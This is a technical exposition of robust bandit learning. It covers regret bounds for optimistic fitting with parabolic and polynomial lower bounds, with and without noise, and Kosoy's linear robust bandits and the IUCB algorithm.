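| Round | Arm | Peak of the chosen bound | Reward | Shortfall from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
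| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.745 | 1 | 0.716 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.365 | 0.833 | 0.579 | 0.221 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first reward, 0.76, rules out tips of height 1 only at arms closer than 0.245 to the starting point. The learner next tries arm 0, the leftmost arm where such a tip is still possible, and gets a reward of only 0.3. That rules out tips of height 1 at every arm below 0.418, so the learner moves to 0.745, on the right side of its starting point. After that, no tip of height 1 is possible. The highest remaining tip is at arm 1, where the reward is at the floor again, and the next is at 0.365. By round 6, the highest possible tip is exactly 0.8, at arm 0.6. The reward there is also 0.8, so the learner chooses that arm from then on.

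Its total regret is about 1.34, however long it continues. For this class, a drop of ε from the tip requires a distance of √ε/2, so the counting argument limits the regret to 5. Most of the actual regret comes from the two rounds on the floor, which are also the most informative. A reward that falls 0.5 short of the benchmark rules out any tip at 0.8 or above within 0.354 of the arm played, which is more than a third of the arms.

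Another learner uses the same parabolas but assumes that one of them describes the reward exactly. After the first two rounds, only one parabola passes through both observations, and it peaks at 0.833 at arm 0.365. The learner chooses that arm, receives 0.579, and has no hypothesis left. The optimistic learner chooses the same parabola in round 5 and receives the same reward, but this refutes only one more of its many bounds.

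The exact-fit learner has to be modified to continue. One obvious choice is to fit a parabola to all the observations by least squares and play its peak each time. The observation at arm 0 lies on the floor, where the hill's own parabola would be far below zero, so it pulls every later fit to the left. The learner settles near arm 0.33 and from then on gets a reward of about 0.5 per round, about 0.3 less than the best arm gives. Some random exploration would help, but the designer would see the need for it only by knowing that the model was wrong.

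### Older methods for finding a maximum

Mathematicians have maximized unknown functions with nearly the same algorithm since 1972, when Piyavskii and Shubert each proposed it for functions on an interval. They assumed the function was Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some known number L. Once evaluations at points xᵢ have given values rᵢ, the function at x can be no higher than the smallest rᵢ + L·|xᵢ − x|. The method next evaluates the function where this upper limit is greatest.

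This is the rule from the worked run, with L·|xᵢ − x| in place of 4(xᵢ − x)². The Piyavskii–Shubert method is therefore optimistic fitting with cones, which are lower bounds of the form h − L·|x − z|, although its inventors described it using an upper bound on the function.

The method also works under much weaker conditions than a limit on the slope everywhere. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, assume only that the function f has a maximum at some x* and that

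f(x) ≥ f(x*) − L·|x − x*| for every x.

Away from x*, the function may jump at every point. The condition of Bouttier and colleagues amounts to the incomplete hypothesis that a cone with its tip at the maximum of the reward is a correct lower bound, so the benchmark is the true maximum. Kosoy's setting doesn't require such a cone. If the top of the reward is a spike too narrow for any cone in the class, Bouttier and colleagues' assumption fails, but the learner still reaches the height of the tallest cone that fits under the reward.

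As is usual in optimization, these methods are judged by the best point they have found after a given number of evaluations, however bad the other points were. For a learner that collects the reward at every point it tries, the sum of the losses, or regret, matters. *Regret Analysis of Global Optimization in Univariate Functions with Lipschitz Derivatives* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2021) bounds this sum for functions of one variable. If the only assumption is that the slope is at most L in size, the regret after T rounds is at most 2L·log₂(4T). If the slope itself changes at a limited rate, so that the function is within H·(x − x*)² of its value at any peak or trough x*, the regret is at most 2H for any T.

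The proof for polynomials has the same pattern. With the slope limit alone, there are on the order of 1/ε bad rounds, so the regret grows with the logarithm of T. Flatness at the peak reduces the number to the order of 1/√ε, and the sum stays finite. The assumptions differ, however, because Gokcesu and Gokcesu require the function to be smooth in both directions, so that it can neither fall nor rise too abruptly. The reward in the worked run violates this because it has sharp corners where the hill meets the floor. The counting argument still applies, since it requires only the lower bounds to be smooth, and the reward above them can have any shape.

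### When the class has the wrong width

Munos (2011), in *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness*, made a one-sided assumption of this kind earlier and in a more general form. He requires a function ℓ, which measures how far apart two points are, such that

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ ℓ(x, x*)

for at least one point x* where f is greatest. The measure doesn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so ℓ(x, y) = 4(x − y)² is allowed, and the reward in the worked run meets the condition with it.

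His first algorithm, deterministic optimistic optimization, divides the space into cells and evaluates the function at one point in each. It adds to that value the largest distance, measured by ℓ, from the point to anywhere else in the cell. The sum is an upper limit on the function's maximum if the maximum lies in that cell. The algorithm splits the cell with the highest sum into smaller ones and repeats. This is cruder than finding the best-fitting bound exactly, but each step only requires comparing numbers.

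How fast the algorithm approaches the maximum depends on how well ℓ matches the function. If the function falls away from its maximum like a parabola and ℓ is a parabola of suitable width, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If ℓ is a cone, the error shrinks only like 1/n² after n steps. The exponential rate requires the function to fall at least at a certain pace near its maximum. The guarantee for polynomial lower bounds does not require this, because when the reward stays just below V over a wide range of arms, the learner may need many rounds to rule out a peak among them but loses very little reward in each.

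Munos advises assuming too little smoothness rather than too much. A measure that assumes too much may violate the condition, and the algorithm may then get stuck at a local maximum. With lower bounds, the same mistake lowers the benchmark. Suppose the learner in the worked run uses the flatter parabolas h − (x − z)². They are too wide to fit under the hill up to its top, and the highest correct one peaks at only 0.425, so the learner could settle on an arm that gives only this much reward. But when it starts from 0.5 again, it visits arms 0 and 0.99 and then settles at 0.495, where it expects at least 0.545 and receives 0.756.

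Parabolas that are too steep are safer. A steep parabola lies below a flatter one with the same tip, so it is correct whenever the flatter one is, and the benchmark can only rise as the class becomes steeper. For bounds of the form h − K(x − z)², the counting argument limits the regret to

1 + 2√K,

which is 5 for K = 4 and 21 for K = 100. A designer who is unsure of the width of the hill can thus choose parabolas 25 times as steep for at most 16 additional units of regret in the guarantee, spread over the learner's whole life.

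Munos's second algorithm, simultaneous optimistic optimization, doesn't need to know ℓ. In each pass, it goes through the cells from the largest size to the smallest. It splits at most one cell of each size, and only if the value there is at least as high as at the cells it has already split in that pass. This covers every cell that could look best under some choice of ℓ. In the most favourable case, the error shrinks exponentially in √n instead of n. However, his guarantee is for the best point found, and a learner that kept splitting cells in this way would keep losing reward to exploration. With a fixed and fairly steep class, the learner can stop exploring once an arm's reward matches the most optimistic remaining bound, which is an advantage for total regret.

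## What noise and extra dimensions cost

When rewards are noisy, a lower bound applies only to the average reward, so a single low reward does not refute it as it would without noise. The learner therefore has to try an arm many times before it can reject a hypothesis's bound for that arm. The total number of trials depends mainly on how many separate places the learner has to test. It is moderate for a handful of arms, but can be enormous in a space of arms with many dimensions, even if the hypotheses have few parameters.

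### A few arms with noisy rewards

Suppose there are A arms with rewards between 0 and 1. For every arm a and every q from 0 to 1, the class contains the hypothesis that arm a's mean reward is at least q, whatever else happens. If this hypothesis is true, nature can still respond to the history in any way that keeps that mean at q or higher. The benchmark V is the highest q in any true hypothesis, and a* is the arm in that hypothesis.

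The upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for ordinary bandits, also works here. The learner plays every arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest index,

index = average reward of the arm so far + √(ln T / n),

where n is the number of times it has played the arm and T is the total number of rounds. This is optimistic fitting with an allowance for noise, because the index is roughly the highest q that the arm's rewards have not yet made implausible.

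Textbook proofs for this rule use the fixed mean of every arm. Here the arms other than a* may have no fixed mean, so the proof has to use the rewards the learner collects. Like the proof for polynomials, the proof below is new, though its parts are standard.

**Step 1: the index of a* stays high.** Each time the learner plays a*, the expected reward given the history is at least V. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a sum of such rewards can fall below its expectation, even if each reward's distribution depends on earlier outcomes. It implies that the first n rewards from a* add up to less than nV − √(n ln T) with probability at most 1/T². Since n takes at most T values, the index of a* never falls below V with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

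**Step 2: every arm has paid nearly V per play.** Suppose the index of a* does stay that high, and consider the last time the learner plays some arm a. Let n be the number of earlier plays of a, and S their total reward. The learner chose a for its index, which was therefore at least V, so

S ≥ nV − √(n ln T).

The last play can add at most 1 to the shortfall. If the learner plays arm a in n_a rounds, the arm's total reward is therefore at least V·n_a − 1 − √(n_a ln T).

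**Step 3: adding up the arms.** The numbers n_a add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is greatest when they are all equal, which makes it √(AT). The unlikely failure in step 1 costs at most T with probability 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. Hence

regret ≤ A + 1 + √(A·T·ln T).

For ten arms, this is about 970 after 10,000 rounds (0.097 per round) and about 11,800 after a million rounds (0.012 per round). Without noise, the total would never exceed 9, because a single bad reward from any of the other nine arms would rule out that arm.

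No algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. An ordinary bandit is a special case in which the best lower bound on each arm's mean reward is the mean itself, so V is the mean of the best arm. In her thesis, Kosoy cites a theorem that every learner has regret of at least √(AT)/10 on some ordinary bandit with rewards of −1 and 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this lower bound is half as large.

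An example with two arms shows how the rule handles a changing environment. Arm A gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Arm B gives 1 the first 1,000 times the learner plays it and 0 after that. Only A has a positive guarantee, so V is 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays B about 2,130 times, including more than 1,100 times after the rewards have stopped. But it collects 1,000 from B, and the benchmark for 2,130 rounds is 1,065, so its regret is about 65, well within the limit of 432.

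Appel and Kosoy warn that an estimator that averages past outcomes can overestimate rewards by a total proportional to T. Similarly, while arm B is giving no reward, its average reward is still around a half or more, and these overestimates add up to about 750. They do little harm here because the learner has already received the rewards that raised the average.

### Why the learner doesn't need to randomize

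Algorithms that compete with the best arm in hindsight have to choose at random. Suppose there are two arms and the learner follows a deterministic rule. An opponent who knows the rule can predict each choice and set that arm's reward to 0 and the other's to 1. The learner then earns nothing in T rounds, whereas the arm it chose less often would have earned at least T/2. Random choice protects the learner because the opponent in an adversarial bandit sets the rewards without seeing the current choice.

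Regret against the guarantee, however, is zero in this example. Each arm gives reward 0 whenever the learner plays it, so no true hypothesis in the class guarantees more than 0, and the benchmark is 0. Randomizing couldn't protect the learner, because nature sees the arm before setting the reward. The index rule is deterministic apart from ties, and its proof holds even if nature knows the whole rule.

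### Parabolas in several dimensions

The bound for finitely many arms is useless when there are infinitely many, so the hypotheses have to relate the arms to each other. Let the arms be the points of the cube [0,1]^k, for example all combinations of k settings on a machine, and let each hypothesis be a lower bound of the form

f(x) = h − c|x − z|².

The tip z can be anywhere in the cube, its height h is at most 1, and the designer fixes the steepness c. The k coordinates of the tip and its height give the class k + 1 parameters. For k = 1, the class is the set of fixed-width parabolas from the worked run without noise.

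The counting argument for that case extends to any k. Without noise, an arm that pays less than V − ε again rules out all later choices with a tip within √(ε/c) of it. Balls of half that radius around the bad arms therefore don't overlap. The cube has room for at most a constant times

(c/ε)^(k/2)

of them, where the constant depends only on k. Integrating this number over ε, with a cap at T because there are only T rounds, gives a limit on the total regret:

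- for k = 1, a constant, 1 + 2√c;
- for k = 2, a multiple of log T;
- for k > 2, a multiple of T^(1 − 2/k).

In three or more dimensions, no learner can achieve a lower exponent. Suppose the reward is ½ everywhere except on one small bump, where it rises along a parabola of steepness c to ½ + ε. The bump's radius is √(ε/c). A learner that tries an arm outside the bump learns only that the bump is somewhere else, so it has to search the possible places one by one. With c = 4 and ε = 0.01, the radius is 0.05, and the k-dimensional cube has room for at least 10^k separate bumps, which is 10 on a line and ten billion in ten dimensions. If the whole reward were exactly a parabola of steepness 4, its values at 11 suitable arms would locate the tip in ten dimensions.

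### The rate with noise

A learner facing noise can replace the cube with a finite grid. Divide each side into m equal parts, and use the centre of each small cube as an arm. No tip is more than √k/(2m) from the nearest centre, so if a bound with its tip at height V is true, that centre pays at least

V − ck/(4m²)

on average. The proof for finitely many arms then applies with A = m^k and this slightly lower benchmark. The total regret is at most

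T·ck/(4m²) + m^k + 1 + √(m^k·T·ln T).

A finer grid reduces the first term but gives the learner more arms to test. The two main terms balance when m is about T^(1/(k+4)), which makes the regret of order

T^((k+2)/(k+4)),

up to logarithmic factors.

The example of a small bump on a flat reward also shows that this exponent is the best possible. In this version, each arm returns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except that the probability of a 1 rises to ½ + ε at the top of the bump. We can divide the cube into M ≈ (c/(4ε))^(k/2) cells, each just large enough for one bump, and compare how the learner behaves when a given cell contains a bump with how it behaves when there is no bump.

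Only plays inside that cell can reveal the difference. Each adds at most 4ε² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart, as long as ε is at most 0.4. If there is no bump, the learner plays in an average cell T/M times. Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a limit on how much the learner's behaviour can change. Averaged over all positions of the bump, the expected number of plays in the right cell is therefore at most

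T/M + T·ε·√(2T/M).

If M is at least 4 and T is at most M/(8ε²), this is at most ¾T. The learner then misses the bump in at least a quarter of the rounds on average and loses ε each time, so for some position of the bump its regret is at least εT/4. This lower bound is strongest for the largest ε that satisfies the condition on T, which is of order T^(−2/(k+4)). The lower bound then has the same exponent in T as the upper bound.

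With c = 4 and ε = 0.01, the argument covers up to 12,500 rounds on a line and 12.5 trillion in ten dimensions. Throughout that time, any learner loses at least 0.0025 per round on average for some position of the bump. Every arm's distribution stays fixed, so nature doesn't need to adapt to the learner.

If the mean reward is exactly one of these parabolas, however, it is a linear function of k + 2 features of the arm: a constant, the k coordinates and |x|². Kosoy's thesis cites a theorem by Dani, Hayes and Kakade that bounds the regret for linear bandits with D features by a multiple of D√T, up to logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions therefore affects the size of the regret but not the exponent of T.

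| Dimensions k | Parameters h and z | Lower bounds without noise | Lower bounds with noise | Exact parabola with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | bounded | T^0.60 | T^0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | at most log T | T^0.67 | T^0.50 |
| 10 | 11 | T^0.80 | T^0.86 | T^0.50 |

Differences between exponents are easy to underestimate. When the exponent is 0.50, halving the average regret per round takes 4 times as many rounds. With noisy lower bounds, it takes 5.7 times as many on a line, 8 times as many in two dimensions, and 128 times as many in ten.

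Noise and extra dimensions also weaken the advice to choose fairly steep parabolas. On a line without noise, parabolas 25 times as steep added little regret. With noise, regret in k dimensions grows with the steepness c as c^(k/(k+4)), so parabolas 25 times as steep roughly double it on a line and multiply it by about ten in ten dimensions.

### Polynomials on a line with noise

The grid also answers the question of how noise affects Kosoy's original class, the polynomials of degree at most d on the interval from 0 to 1. With the arms written as angles, as in the noiseless proof, a polynomial falls from its peak by at most d²/4 times the squared difference in angle. An evenly spaced grid of angles then gives a regret of order

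d^(2/5)·T^(3/5),

again up to logarithms. For any degree of 2 or more, the exponent can't be lower, because the class contains parabolas of steepness ½ and the bump argument works with those.

The number of parameters therefore matters little on a line. Going from degree 2 to degree 100 increases the number of parameters from 3 to 101 but multiplies the regret limit by only about 5. The parabolas in ten dimensions have just 11 parameters but a far worse exponent. The regret limit depends on the number of separate places where a small bump could be, which grows mainly with the dimension of the space of arms.

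### When the reward has a clear peak

The slow rates come from rewards that are nearly flat just below the benchmark. The same difficulty arises in ordinary bandit theory, which has a partial way around it. In *X-Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010) studied ordinary bandits with almost any set of arms. Their basic condition, which resembles the one in Munos's method for rewards without noise, limits how quickly the mean reward may fall away from its maxima. It again allows squared distance as the measure.

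Their algorithm, hierarchical optimistic optimization, also divides the arms more finely where the rewards look promising. It splits the space into two regions, splits each of those into two, and so on, and records the average reward of every region it has played. A region's index is this average plus two allowances, one for noise and one for how far below the peak the rewards in a region of that size may lie. If both halves of a region have lower indices than the region itself, the algorithm lowers the region's index to the higher of the two. In each round, it starts with the whole space, repeatedly moves to the half with the higher index until it reaches a region it has not played, and plays an arm there.

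Bubeck and colleagues show that regret can be of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, in a cube of any dimension when the mean reward has finitely many maxima and falls away from each like a known power of the distance. For a parabola-like peak, the reward must fall roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. The arms whose mean reward is within ε of the maximum then lie in a ball of radius proportional to √ε. A bump of height ε has a radius of the same order, so the number of places to test near the maximum stays about the same as ε shrinks.

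That number can still be large. It is of order 2^k in k dimensions, or about a thousand in ten, if the reward falls at only a quarter of the assumed steepness. The analysis also assumes that each arm's distribution stays fixed, whereas the grid argument allows the rewards to change in response to the learner.

Without the condition in the other direction, knowing that the reward is smooth doesn't help much. Rounding off the edges of the bump makes the mean reward smooth everywhere but keeps the bump's height and width at the same order of magnitude. The exponent (k+2)/(k+4) therefore also applies to ordinary bandits in which the mean reward has limited curvature and peaks away from the edges of the cube. Allowing for jumps elsewhere doesn't worsen the exponent for a learner that relies only on parabolic lower bounds.

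For cones, which have a sharp tip and straight sides, the drop is proportional to the distance instead of its square. The same balance gives an exponent of (k+1)/(k+2), which is 0.67 in one dimension, 0.75 in two and 0.92 in ten. Bubeck and colleagues prove that their algorithm is optimal in the worst case when the drop is measured by a metric, as it is for cones. Squared distance is not a metric, so their proof doesn't cover parabolas, and the lower limit there comes from the bump argument.

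### Inequalities and the number of parameters

Kosoy's 2025 article on linear robust bandits excludes reward lower bounds like these. She writes that simple examples in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward "often have poor regret bounds". She adds in a footnote that this was an obstacle in her early attempts, but doesn't give the argument there.

Kosoy did work out one example without noise elsewhere. Both the arms and the hypotheses are points on a unit sphere, and hypothesis h is that each arm a pays at least the scalar product h·a. For unit vectors,

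h·a = 1 − ½|h − a|²,

so each hypothesis is again a parabolic lower bound, with its tip at a = h and a steepness of ½. If nature pays 1 − ε wherever the true hypothesis allows it, each observation rules out only the hypotheses within about √(2ε) of the arm. On a sphere of dimension d, the learner may then need on the order of ε^(−d/2) rounds to find the right one. This is the same count as for parabolas in the cube, and adding noise makes the problem harder still.

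She is right to say "often", because inequalities alone don't make learning slow. With finitely many arms, the index rule achieves a √T rate up to a logarithmic factor, and Appel and Kosoy obtain a √T rate for certain inequality hypotheses in environments with finitely many states and actions. Learning is slow when there are very many arms and a low reward at one of them refutes only bounds that peak nearby. If the mean reward is exactly a parabola, a surprisingly high reward is as informative as a surprisingly low one, and observations far from the peak help to locate it. But a lower bound is compatible with any higher reward, so observing a flat reward in one place gives almost no information about a bump elsewhere.

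Kosoy's conjecture that optimistic fitting converges fast thus holds for her own example without noise. With noise, the learner still reaches the benchmark at a reasonable rate on a line, though more slowly than with exact polynomials. She also expected this to be a special case of a general result for low-dimensional classes, which fails if "low-dimensional" means only that the hypotheses have few parameters. When observations can refute a hypothesis from one side only, a general theorem also has to limit the number of places where a better reward could be hidden. Kosoy chose to change the form of the hypotheses instead. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post introducing her thesis, she lists as one of its surprising findings that credal sets defined by equalities are easier to learn than general convex sets.

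## Hypotheses stated as equalities: linear robust bandits

If a hypothesis fixes an average exactly, observations can contradict it by averaging too high or too low, whereas only low averages can contradict a lower bound on reward. Kosoy's theory of linear robust bandits uses hypotheses that fix some features of the expected outcome exactly and leave the rest unspecified. Regret over T rounds then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the set of arms is high-dimensional.

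### Outcomes and equations

In the traffic example, each outcome lists the day's trips on the three roads, and a hypothesis consists of two equations,

E[beach trips + cinema trips] = θ₁ and E[crossing trips] = θ₂,

and the learner doesn't know θ₁ or θ₂. Suppose they are 600 and 400. Nature may send 500 people to the beach and 100 to the cinema on a sunny day, and 50 and 550 on a rainy one. No fixed average for the beach road would describe this, but both equations hold. Nature also can't blur the total by switching back and forth, because an average of points that satisfy a linear equation satisfies it too. The mean of the daily totals therefore approaches 600 whatever the weather does.

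In this example, every setting of the lights reveals both numbers, so the learner doesn't need to explore. In general, the equations may change with the arm, and the learner's choice of arm then determines what it can find out.

Kosoy represents outcomes as points in a bounded convex set D. If there are finitely many outcomes, each becomes a corner of D, which is a triangle for three outcomes and a tetrahedron for four. The expected outcome is then the list of their probabilities. She makes four assumptions.

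1. For each arm, a hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome. The rest of the distribution may change from round to round.
2. The allowed expected outcomes are all the points of D that satisfy some linear equations. Geometrically, a line, a plane or a flat space of higher dimension cuts through D.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome with a limited slope. If the reward isn't convex, Kosoy replaces it with the largest convex function that never exceeds it. This leaves every guaranteed value unchanged but may increase the slope.
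4. A vector θ with finitely many coordinates identifies each hypothesis, and its equations are linear in θ as well as in the outcome. They may depend on the arm in any continuous way, but every arm must have the same number of independent equations and at least one allowed outcome.

The second assumption excludes inequalities, and it is demanding because the modeller has to find a feature whose average stays fixed. If the expected number of leisure trips drifts between 570 and 630 with the seasons, every equation with a fixed θ₁ is false and the regret bound no longer applies. It would be true that the expected number stays between 570 and 630, but the assumption excludes this hypothesis because it is an inequality.

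### When the learner sees only the reward

If the outcome is only a reward between 0 and 1, D is an interval. A linear equation then either holds at a single point, which fixes the mean reward as in an ordinary bandit, or holds at every point. It can't express a lower bound such as "at least 0.7".

Kosoy's remedy is to represent a reward r by the point (r, r², …, rⁿ), so that equations can also constrain the averages of its powers. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the hypothesis is E[r²] = 0.49. The mean reward is then at least 0.49, because r² is never more than r, and at most 0.7, because the square of the mean can't exceed the mean of the squares. Nature can attain the lower bound by giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.49 and 0 otherwise, and the upper bound by always giving 0.7.

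The equation therefore guarantees a mean reward of at least 0.49 without fixing its exact value. Unlike the bound "at least 0.49", the equation is false if the arm always gives a reward of 0.9, since the average of r² is then 0.81. This makes the equation easier to test, but fewer environments satisfy it.

### A line that turns with the arm

An example from Kosoy's thesis shows how a learner can find the right arm when nature controls part of the outcome. The outcome is red, blue or green, and only green gives a reward, of 1. Each arm is an angle x, and the true hypothesis is an unknown angle θ. The probability distributions over the three colours form a triangle. When the learner plays x, nature must choose a distribution on the straight line through the triangle's centre at angle x + θ.

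The best arm makes this line parallel to the side between red and blue, so green has probability 1/3 at every point on the line. Any other line gets closer to that side in one direction, so nature can choose a point on it where green has probability below 1/3. The guaranteed value is therefore 1/3.

Suppose the learner guesses θ and plays the arm that would be best if the guess were right. Over many rounds, it sees red 60% of the time, blue 20% and green 20%. This average lies on the line from the red corner through the centre, 30 degrees away from the direction the learner wanted. The learner turns its arm by 30 degrees, and from then on it sees green a third of the time whatever nature does.

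Nature could have hidden the angle by staying at the centre of the triangle, where all the lines cross, but then green would have appeared a third of the time and the learner would have had no regret. To push the reward below the guarantee, nature has to leave the centre. Any point away from the centre determines the line, so one such average rules out all the other angles, however far they are from the learner's guess.

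### The IUCB algorithm

Real averages are noisy, so the learner can't determine the line exactly. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses and shrinks it in stages.

1. Put every hypothesis in the confidence set.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set with the highest guaranteed value, and select its best arm.
3. Play this arm repeatedly and keep the average outcome. After n plays, find all the parameter vectors whose equations the average satisfies exactly. Let ρ be the distance from these to the farthest hypothesis in the confidence set. Stop once √n·ρ is at least 2(D_Z + 1)η, where D_Z is the number of coordinates of θ and η is an allowance for noise.
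4. Remove every hypothesis that is more than η/√n away from the vectors found in step 3, and return to step 2.

Because the equations are linear in θ, the vectors found in step 3 form a flat space such as a line or a plane. Step 4 keeps the hypotheses in a thin slab around this space and discards those on both sides.

The stopping rule makes the learner wait until the cut is worthwhile. If θ has ten coordinates, the farthest hypothesis must be at least 22 times as far away as the noise allowance. Halving ρ makes the stage four times as long. When all the plausible hypotheses agree closely with the average outcome, the learner may play the same arm in every remaining round. It loses little by doing so, because the optimistic hypothesis is one of the plausible ones and was nearly right about the outcomes the learner received.

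### Why regret grows like √T

The first step of the proof is to bound the noise. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the average of n outcomes satisfies the true equations up to an error of order 1/√n, whichever distributions nature picks. A suitable η therefore keeps the true hypothesis in the confidence set with high probability. As long as it stays there, the guaranteed value of the optimistic hypothesis is at least the benchmark.

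Within one stage, the average reward is at least the reward of the average outcome, because the reward is convex. Since the reward's slope is limited, this average falls short of the optimistic value by at most the distance from the average outcome to the nearest outcome the optimistic hypothesis allows. That distance is at most a multiple of ρ, and until the stage ends, ρ is less than 2(D_Z + 1)η/√n. The learner therefore loses at most a multiple of D_Z·η·√n over a stage of n rounds.

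To count the stages, Kosoy proves that if a cut reduces a D-dimensional convex set to 1/(D + 1) of its width in some direction, the set loses at least 1/e² of its volume, or about 13.5%. The stopping rule requires such a large cut because a milder one might remove almost nothing. For example, cutting the top third off a ten-dimensional cone removes less than one part in 50,000 of its volume.

A set that keeps losing a fixed fraction of its volume eventually becomes very thin in some direction. Once its width there is about 1/√T, the remaining uncertainty in that direction can add only on the order of √T to the regret over all T rounds. The proof then ignores that direction and repeats the argument in one fewer dimension. No direction is left after D_Z repetitions, so at most on the order of D_Z² ln T stages contribute substantially to the regret. If K stages share T rounds, the sum of the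 square roots of their lengths is at most √(KT). The total regret is therefore of order D_Z²·√T, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's shape.

This count fails for reward lower bounds, because a low reward removes a small ball of hypotheses from the confidence set instead of everything outside a slab. In ten dimensions, a small ball contains a tiny fraction of the volume.

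### What the bound depends on

The full bound on the regret is of order

R·(1/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T + D_Z²·C,

up to logarithmic factors. D_W is the number of independent equations for each arm, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. Kosoy doesn't know whether the factor with D_W is necessary.

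The number S has no counterpart in the classical theory of linear bandits. Each point that satisfies a hypothesis's equations but lies outside D has a distance from D and a distance from the nearest allowed outcome. S is the smallest ratio of the first distance to the second, over all such points, arms and hypotheses. Kosoy calls it a "sine" because it reflects the angle at which the line or plane crosses the boundary of D. S is 1 for a perpendicular crossing and 0 if the plane only grazes D. In the traffic example, the line along which trips shift between the beach and the cinema meets the walls of D at 45 degrees, so S is about 0.71 in ordinary distance.

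A disc shows why grazing is harmful. Let the outcome be a point in a disc of radius 1, let the reward be its horizontal coordinate, and let the hypothesis fix its average height. At height 0, nature can choose any horizontal coordinate from −1 to 1, and an error of 0.005 in the learner's estimate of the height changes its estimate of the guaranteed reward by only about 0.00001. At height 0.995, the range is from −0.1 to 0.1, and at height 1 it is a single point, so the same error can change the guarantee by 0.1.

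| Form of the hypothesis | S |
|---|---|
| One fixed probability, possibly conditional on another event | 1 |
| Conditional probabilities fixed along a sequence of events | 1 |
| Probabilities of k logically independent events | at least 1/k |
| Line at distance q from the centre of a disc of radius 1 | √(1 − q²) |

The other unfamiliar number, R, measures how much the equations vary in their sensitivity to the outcome. A small violation of an equation may mean that the outcome is very close to an allowed one with one arm, but far from it with another. R is roughly the ratio between the greatest and the least sensitivity over all arms and hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy describe it as a generalized condition number, after the quantity that measures how much a system of equations magnifies errors. Multiplying an equation by a constant can change R without changing the equation's meaning, so the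 designer should choose the scaling that makes R smallest.

Ordinary linear bandits are a special case in which S and D_W are both 1 and R is at most 2. With D features, Kosoy's bound for them grows like D²√T, whereas the best possible growth is D√T.

### A patient with one unpredictable symptom

In Kosoy's second example, a doctor sets the doses of several medicines each month, and the patient may have any combination of symptoms A, B and C. Earlier studies showed that the probability of A is f(x) + θ·g(x), where x is the list of doses, f and g are known functions, and θ is an unknown number that differs between patients. The probability of C has the same form, with its own functions and its own unknown number for each of the four combinations of A and B. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypothesis doesn't constrain it.

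The equations are linear even though they involve conditional probabilities. "C has probability p when B is present" means that the probability of B and C together equals p times the probability of B.

To evaluate a choice of doses, the learner works out the worst pattern for B. Suppose that A costs 2 units of suffering, B costs 1 and C costs 10. With certain doses, A has probability 0.2, and C has the following probabilities:

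| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A present | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If A is absent, the expected cost is 3 without B and 2 with it. If A is present, the expected cost is 4 without B and 8 with it. In the worst case, B therefore appears exactly when A does, and the expected cost is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. The doctor can compare doses by their worst-case expected cost without predicting B.

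For this problem, Kosoy calculates that S is 1, R is at most 12, D_Z is 10 and D_W is 5. D_Z is 10 because each of the five unknown numbers takes up two coordinates of θ, one for its value and one for its scale. In her thesis, she treats the example as a "partial conditional bandit", in which outcomes are sequences of events. A hypothesis fixes the probabilities of some events given the earlier ones, and nature controls the rest. All such problems have S = 1, and R is at most four times the length of the sequence. They also include repeated games against an opponent, where nature chooses the opponent's move and the hypothesis fixes the probabilities of the payoff for each pair of moves.

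The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. The thesis contains an explicit version of the bound for finite sets of outcomes. When rewards are between −1 and 1, no learner can lose more than 2T in T rounds. With the medical values, the explicit bound falls below 2T only after more than a trillion monthly prescriptions. IUCB may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy doesn't test it in experiments.

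### Why S and R can't be dropped

The thesis also proves lower limits on regret, which show that S and R are not just artefacts of the proof.

The construction for S starts with a ball in D dimensions and a hidden direction u. In each round, the outcome is either a point in the ball or, rarely, a special signal. Nature chooses the points, and the hypothesis is an equation under which the signal becomes rarer as the points' average position moves further in the direction u. Since the signal's probability can't be negative, that average can't be more than halfway to the edge in that direction. Each of the learner's arms is also a direction, with a high reward when the point lies that way, and the safest arm points away from u.

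Kosoy can make the signal as rare as she likes. If its probability is at most about 3/T, the learner has a fair chance of never seeing it in T rounds. The learner then knows only that the points lie no more than halfway towards u, which is an inequality, and it has to search the sphere for u much as it would search for a small bump. In this case S is small, at least of order 1/T, and the regret is at least of order

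T^((D−3)/(D−1)),

which is T^0.9 in 21 dimensions. It follows that if a regret bound grows like √T times some function of 1/S, that function must grow almost as fast as the square root of 1/S. Kosoy's own bound grows in proportion to 1/S, so the exact dependence is still open.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the limit for R. Kosoy chooses equations that are almost the same under every hypothesis, except on a narrow set of arms about 1/λ wide. The good arm is in this set, and the other arms give almost no information about where it is. S is 1 in this example, but R can be as large as λ + 1. For large λ, regret is at least of order λ/√T, up to a maximum of order T. With 10,000 rounds, a λ of a million is enough to make regret proportional to the number of rounds. In a bound of the form √T times a function of R, that function must therefore grow at least as fast as the cube root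 of R.

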